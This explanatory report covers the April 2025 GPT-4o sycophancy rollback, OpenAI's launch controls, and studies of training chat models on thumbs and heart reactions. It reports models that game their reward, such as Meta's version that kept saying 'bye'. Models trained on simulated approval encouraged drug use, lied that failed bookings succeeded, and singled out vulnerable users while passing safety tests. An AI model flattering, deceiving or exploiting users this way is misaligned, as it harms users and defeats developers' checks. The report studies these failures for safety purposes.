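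The withdrawal fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI said the restored version, from late March, had more balanced behaviour, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. It had tests for those abilities, but its launch process still had none for sycophancy.

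The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases extend beyond the few days when HH was in use. They don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, but they suggest why a model's agreeableness can be a safety issue as well as an annoyance.

### Raters, guidelines and the power to block

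The launch process had most of the parts of Google's, but they were connected differently.

| Part of the process | Google search | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Rater guidelines | Model Spec |
| People who judge by it | Thousands of outside raters | Internal expert testers |
| Score that reflects it | IS, with page quality kept separate | None for sycophancy |
| Signal from users | Clicks and other behaviour | Thumbs, choices between replies, return rate |
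| Who settles a conflict | Launch review | People OpenAI has not named |

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. But OpenAI had not measured whether the new model met this part of it.

OpenAI's expert testers were the closest equivalent to Google's raters. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, but OpenAI wrote that their work also involved "judgment and taste". They spent time talking to the model and reported their impressions, instead of producing scores as Google's raters do. Such impressions are easy to discount in a meeting about launch data, even when the testers know more than the users do.

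A separate sycophancy score, like Google's separate page quality metric, could have warned OpenAI and shown how much worse the new version was.

The testers also could not block the release by themselves. OpenAI had safety evaluations that could stop a launch, but these mostly concerned people trying to misuse the model. It was beginning to evaluate hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception more thoroughly, but used the results more to track progress than to decide launches. ChatGPT flattered people who were not misusing it, so the evaluations that could stop a launch did not cover the problem.

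### Which change caused the sycophancy

Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. On May 2, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The New York Times gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's teams blamed the problem on too much weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

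Some observers suspected the system prompt instead. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a change in the prompt as a possible cause, citing examples collected by Willison and by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. OpenAI's emergency fix shows that the company expected new instructions to reduce the flattery, but not that the old instructions had caused it, because a prompt can also reduce flattery that the model learned in training.

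It is unclear how new the thumbs signal was. On April 29, OpenAI described thumbs-up data as one of the signals it uses to teach its models in general. Three days later, it wrote that the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on this data. OpenAI may have used thumbs data in some other way before, but it did not explain the difference in either post.

GPT-4o had also been trained on another kind of user feedback. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces more of the Wall Street Journal story, which describes how ChatGPT showed users two replies and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day. Staff called training on these choices LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena,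 a public website where visitors choose between two models' replies. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

If OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal only in April, it can't be the whole explanation, because the March version was already sycophantic. The choices between replies may have pushed the model in the same direction earlier.

OpenAI could investigate how the changes affected sycophancy by training versions of the model that each leave out some of them, then comparing how sycophantic the versions are. Covering every combination of three changes would require eight versions. The company had already made many candidates with slightly different recipes, so it may have some of this evidence, but its two posts don't include such a comparison.

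### What OpenAI promised to change

In its May 2 post, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This reverses the reasoning behind the April release, because expert testers' doubts could now stop an update that users liked.

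OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. In the earlier post, it had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. How much this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction, since the return rate had favoured HH.

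Later results suggest that the new measurements helped reduce sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists minimizing sycophancy among the advances in GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. PCWPlus' Hungarian technology article *Egy korszak véget ér* reports the company's figures. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying subscribers.

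Many users disliked GPT-5, which they found colder. Complaints had exposed the problem in April, but in August they helped persuade OpenAI to give paying subscribers access again to GPT-4o, the model it had been trying to improve on. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

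In December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and named LM Arena as a place where OpenAI should lead. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing. These statements are compatible, since a company can use feedback more while limiting its effects. But OpenAI did not say how much weight it gives each source or what happens when users and experts disagree.

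OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, two weeks after announcing the plan (OpenAI, 2026). To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, another Wall Street Journal story, reports that officials cited as one reason the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because users had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a submenu for every new chat. Still, OpenAI was willing to remove a model that some people were very attached to, in contrast to its decision the previous August.

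### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 documents contain more evidence on its safety tests than on how it uses feedback. *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which OpenAI published with a revised ChatGPT model, includes safety evaluations for mental health and, for the first time, for users under 18. OpenAI ran the evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, which represent most use. This disclosure is a clear improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI released a major personality change with few details.

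OpenAI still publishes mainly offline evaluations, which are what its system cards report except where noted, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Readers can therefore see much of what the company tested before a launch, but usually not how users responded in live experiments or whether their approval outweighed a poor result on another test.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also introduced an earlier control, an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use (*alignment* means that a model acts as its developers intend). *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes the evaluation as part of OpenAI's protection against harmful cyber actions, so this is not evidence that a flattering model would fail it.

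OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) also has little direct bearing on thumbs-up data. It covers how OpenAI contains models during research, tests and monitors them when staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. Sycophancy could count as a form of misalignment, but the document has no section on user feedback or personality. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, focuses on the most serious risks and on new legal requirements.

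The commitment of May 2025 therefore still seems to be OpenAI's clearest public rule for a launch that users like and experts distrust. How well it works depends partly on the experts' standard. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in the autumn of 2026, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and do not explain what to do in difficult cases. Testers need the most help with difficult cases, since warmth and flattery are hard to tell apart except at the extremes.

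Outside assessors may eventually provide better evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If such assessors could also see the launch reports for ordinary ChatGPT updates, they could check whether OpenAI has ever withheld an update that users preferred because its testers objected to it.

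## Training chat models on users' thumbs and reactions

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined too many changes to show the effect of users' thumbs ratings alone. Other experiments isolate that effect better. Meta trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight they gave to users' approval, and academic researchers trained models to please simulated users.

### What a thumb measures

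Thumbs ratings are better evidence than clicks in that users give them after seeing the reply, whereas they click on a search result before reading the page. The ratings are also explicit judgments, so analysts don't have to infer satisfaction from behaviour. But users decide whether to rate a reply, when, and what counts as good, while raters score whatever the company sends them, using written guidelines.

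Very few users rate a chatbot's replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of their conversations. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can hold down a reply to add a heart, known as a love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do so for about 0.1% of messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found written praise in 1.25% of users' messages, because satisfied users often just end the conversation. Counting thumbs misses their satisfaction, much as counting clicks misses good abandonment in search.

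A large service still collects plenty of thumbs ratings, but the people who give them may not be typical. In the invented example below, two versions of a model, one of which flatters users, each answer 10,000 people. Satisfied users of the flattering version are twice as likely to give a thumbs-up as satisfied users of the other, perhaps because praise puts them in a generous mood.

| Invented example | Plain version | Flattering version |
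|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs up | 40 (0.5% of satisfied users) | 70 (1% of satisfied users) |
| Thumbs down | 20 (1% of dissatisfied users) | 30 (1% of dissatisfied users) |
| Thumbs up as a share of all thumbs | 67% | 70% |

The flattering version gets a higher approval rate even though it satisfies fewer people. More data would make both versions' rates more precise but wouldn't change which one is higher.

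Users sometimes praise a chat model for the wrong thing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the praise and complaints that people write in the chat itself. On a website where people test chat models, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. In a second collection of conversations, closer to everyday use, the prompts that led to praise were better than average, so praise there may reflect good answers to demanding questions.

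Users also rate one reply at a time, with no alternative beside it, so it is hard to tell whether they liked the reply or just the conversation so far. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters using a public data set in which people had chosen between two replies to the same prompt. They kept one reply from each pair, labelled it as accepted or rejected, and trained a reward model, which predicts how good a reply is, on these single labels. It was only 3% less accurate at choosing between replies than a model trained on the pairs. Single thumbs can therefore be nearly as informative as comparisons, but somebody had judged every pair in this data set, so the test avoided the problem that only some users choose to respond.

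### Meta's experiment with love reactions

Han and colleagues trained on hearts instead of thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would stay. People whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that better replies caused both the hearts and the return visits. People who enjoy chatbots may give more hearts and also come back more often.

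The team trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%, about 100 times the real rate, to give the model enough examples. A predicted 10% therefore corresponds to roughly 0.1% in real use, so the score is mainly useful for comparing replies. Given one later reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

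Within that limit, the score predicted users' behaviour very well. The team scored ten earlier chat models' replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live experiments. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score to help decide which models to release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But nobody had trained those ten models to earn hearts, and a score can become less reliable once a model learns to maximise it.

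For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. At each step, the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one that the reward model scored highest. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both based on the judgments of paid annotators. They differed only in the weight on love reactions. In the live experiment, each version answered at least a million prompts.

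| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average love score before the live experiment | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are large relative to the baseline but small in absolute terms. Per million prompts, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. Han and colleagues calculated a 3% probability that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the moderate version's. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The aggressive version's 28% gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

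The helpfulness score has no natural zero, so a percentage change in it means little. Reward models of this type usually convert a gap of *d* points between two replies into the probability that an annotator prefers the higher one:

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If Meta did not rescale its scores, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply to one from that version about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. Meta considered the moderate version a healthy balance.

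Both trained versions became more cheerful, and the largest gains in hearts were in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive version also learned to exploit the reward. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then said it again after each new message. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one as they leave. A reply's place in the conversation affects its chance of getting a heart, much as a search result's place on the page affects its chance of being clicked.

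Han and colleagues saw this exploitation only in the aggressive version. Yet both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and in one published example, the moderate version answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." This may be partly because Meta used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so replies to the love prompts got no helpfulness score that could have penalized a needless farewell. Han and colleagues suggested rewarding love only when a reply is also very helpful, but left this to future work.

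### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Five months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed what could happen when approval is the main reward. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training, and used a second language model to play the users and rate the replies. They then trained the chat model to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

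The researchers built four settings. In one, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the model highly for giving it. In another, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users who couldn't see the failure disliked being told about it. The third involved advice on trying something harmful for the first time, and the fourth involved questions about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and theft, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views.

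Realistically, not everyone would reward such behaviour, so in the first setting the researchers varied the share of users who did, whom they called "gameable". Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose encouragement raises approval by 50 points among the 2% and lowers it by 50 points among the other 98%. A model that encourages everyone loses 48 points on average (0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 50), but a model that encourages only the 2% gains one point. Training for approval therefore favours the second model, and a company that looked only at average approval would see a slight improvement.

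The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly:

- Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.
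- Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training. With 2% of users gameable, the difference from the original model disappeared entirely.

The study's main weakness is that a language model generated the ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that the setting about first-time harmful behaviour was unrealistic, but replied that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users sometimes reward harmful replies, which is hard to dispute. Their main experiments also lacked the separate rewards for helpfulness and safety that Meta used, so they show what a model can learn from approval when little else restrains it.

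### What later experiments confirmed and corrected

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models of different sizes. Some models again learned to treat gameable users worse than other users. Larger models exploited users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving general advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72).

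To find the cause of the reversal, the researchers made the general advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to stop exploitation from increasing with model size. The pattern came close to that of the therapy setting only after they also removed differences in how gameable users wrote. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit sign that a user is vulnerable, but also better at noticing and exploiting a tone that suggests the user wants validation.

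Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to emerge whatever the training method, since its cause is imperfect feedback, but Eshuijs and colleagues found that the method matters. Williams and colleagues trained on the ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply that delighted one user could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write. With this method, safety training gave some protection because it made harmful replies rare. Two models without safety training exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chat models did.

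Developers would struggle to predict which models are at risk. Eshuijs and colleagues examined seven safety benchmarks, and most did not predict exploitation. A model's sycophancy score before training was a strong predictor in the general advice setting but not in the therapy setting. The models' replies before training were also poor predictors.

These models were small, and the users were again simulated, so they may want different things from real users. In the two advice settings, the simulated users gave higher ratings to replies that asked them a question, whereas Meta's models asked fewer follow-up questions after training on heart reactions from real users.

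Other research challenges the idea that sycophancy comes mainly from people's approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting evidence. One study found sycophancy in models that had only learned from text, but a later attempt did not find it in OpenAI's equivalent models. A comparison of 17 models found that training meant to align them with people's wishes made sycophancy worse.

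*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy in each of three models, then measured how strongly the models' training examples matched it. OLMo 3 was the only model for which data recording people's preferences scored as more sycophantic than the sample replies that developers give models to imitate. A company that stopped training on thumbs could therefore still produce a sycophantic model. But neither paper contradicts Meta's experiment, in which giving more weight to users' approval changed a model's behaviour while the rest of the training stayed the same.

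### Users' approval and expert judgment

The largest comparison of thumbs with another judgment comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of its chatbot Claude had rated. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could lead people to believe something false, leave a moral judgment to Claude, or act against their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

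The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had already happened. If users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, approval was well below average, and many expressed regret. If they had adopted a false belief, approval was still above average, since people can't mark down an error they haven't noticed, as with misleading clickbait.

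Sharma and colleagues caution that each thumb applied to a whole conversation and that they don't know how users would have rated a different reply. The classifier was also a language model rather than a panel of experts. People who choose to give feedback may differ from other users, so the result doesn't show how often the two judgments conflict in general.

Studies of medical advice include human experts, though they did not use thumbs. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India that showed people conversations with two chatbots, one that prescribed medicine and one that declined to. Participants found the prescribing chatbot more credible and often took advice to rest as a failure to treat the patient. One asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor and be sent home without a tablet.

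*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which some patients could use a chatbot in connection with a medical visit. About 83% of them said they were very satisfied with the visit, compared with 86% of other patients, and they thought communication with the physician had gone less smoothly. Physicians, however, thought the patients with chatbot access were better prepared and communicated more clearly. The survey respondents were a selected group, and they rated the visit, not the chatbot's replies.

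Users and experts can also agree. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), both groups rated AI-written health counselling at around 4 out of 5 on most questions. But the six experts' individual averages for correctness ranged from 2.75 to 4.88, so a company that replaces thumbs with expert ratings needs several experts and a clear standard.

### Where user feedback has helped

Complaints may be more useful than praise, because they often explain what was missing. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare a chatbot's first reply with its second attempt, made after the user had complained. The reward model scored the second attempt higher 58% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it didn't.

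Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite replies to address users' complaints, and trained a chat model on the rewritten replies. Using the content of the complaints improved the chat model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. They also found that simply training a model to favour praised replies and avoid criticised ones can make it worse.

Meta has had more success with engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long live experiments. Meta tried predicting several user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the person continued the conversation. It found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so it made trained annotators' preferences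 the main reward. It kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, and used them only to select training examples.

Users' prompts were useful even without their ratings. When Meta trained the same model on prompts from its latest users instead of older ones, active users engaged 10.6% more.

This success is little evidence of honesty. Meta's annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, so their judgment was not an independent check on engagement. Nie and colleagues list refusals, emojis and preachy tone among their main response metrics, but not sycophancy. They counted a rise in positive sentiment, from about 45% of replies to 60%, as an improvement.

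### Remedies and their evidence

One remedy is to ask for feedback later, when people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was

lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

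Someone who needs an 8K television and pays $1,250 when a suitable one costs $1,000 scores 0.8. When the researchers trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked.

The researchers then simulated each purchase and showed the evaluator the outcome before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the customers' real benefit now rose together. The simulation did not depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot could not get a better rating by raising false hopes. A study with human participants also found improvements in both measures.

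Shopping suits this method because a television either has the feature or doesn't. The effects of months of flattery are much harder to simulate. Waiting for real outcomes is also difficult. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from single replies. A later measure isn't necessarily better either, as the return rate in OpenAI's live experiment showed.

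Meta's love experiment directly supports limiting the weight of user feedback, because the lower weight reduced helpfulness much less than the higher one. But the right limit depends on the other rewards, and even a weight of 0.1 nearly tripled the use of "bye".

Nie and colleagues limit how often a reward model may prefer a new version's replies to the old version's, instead of limiting the weight. They check this rate before each release. For version 12, the reward model preferred the new replies 70.7% of the time on conversations from ordinary users but only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live experiment, the amount of engagement among active users then fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats any rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to exploit the reward, and later versions that stayed below this limit increased engagement again. One failed release is weak evidence for setting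 the limit at exactly 65%, but the gap between the two rates was a useful warning that took no extra work to collect.

Separate evaluations work only if they cover the conversations in which a model might misbehave. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could recognise open encouragement of drug use but often missed subtler manipulation, such as discouraging a user from booking. They recommended inspecting conversations like those used in training, since general tests may never include the cues that trigger the behaviour. A company could report results separately for vulnerable users, so that good results for the majority do not hide harm to them. These experiments tested automated judges, so they only indirectly support OpenAI's May 2025 rule about human testers.
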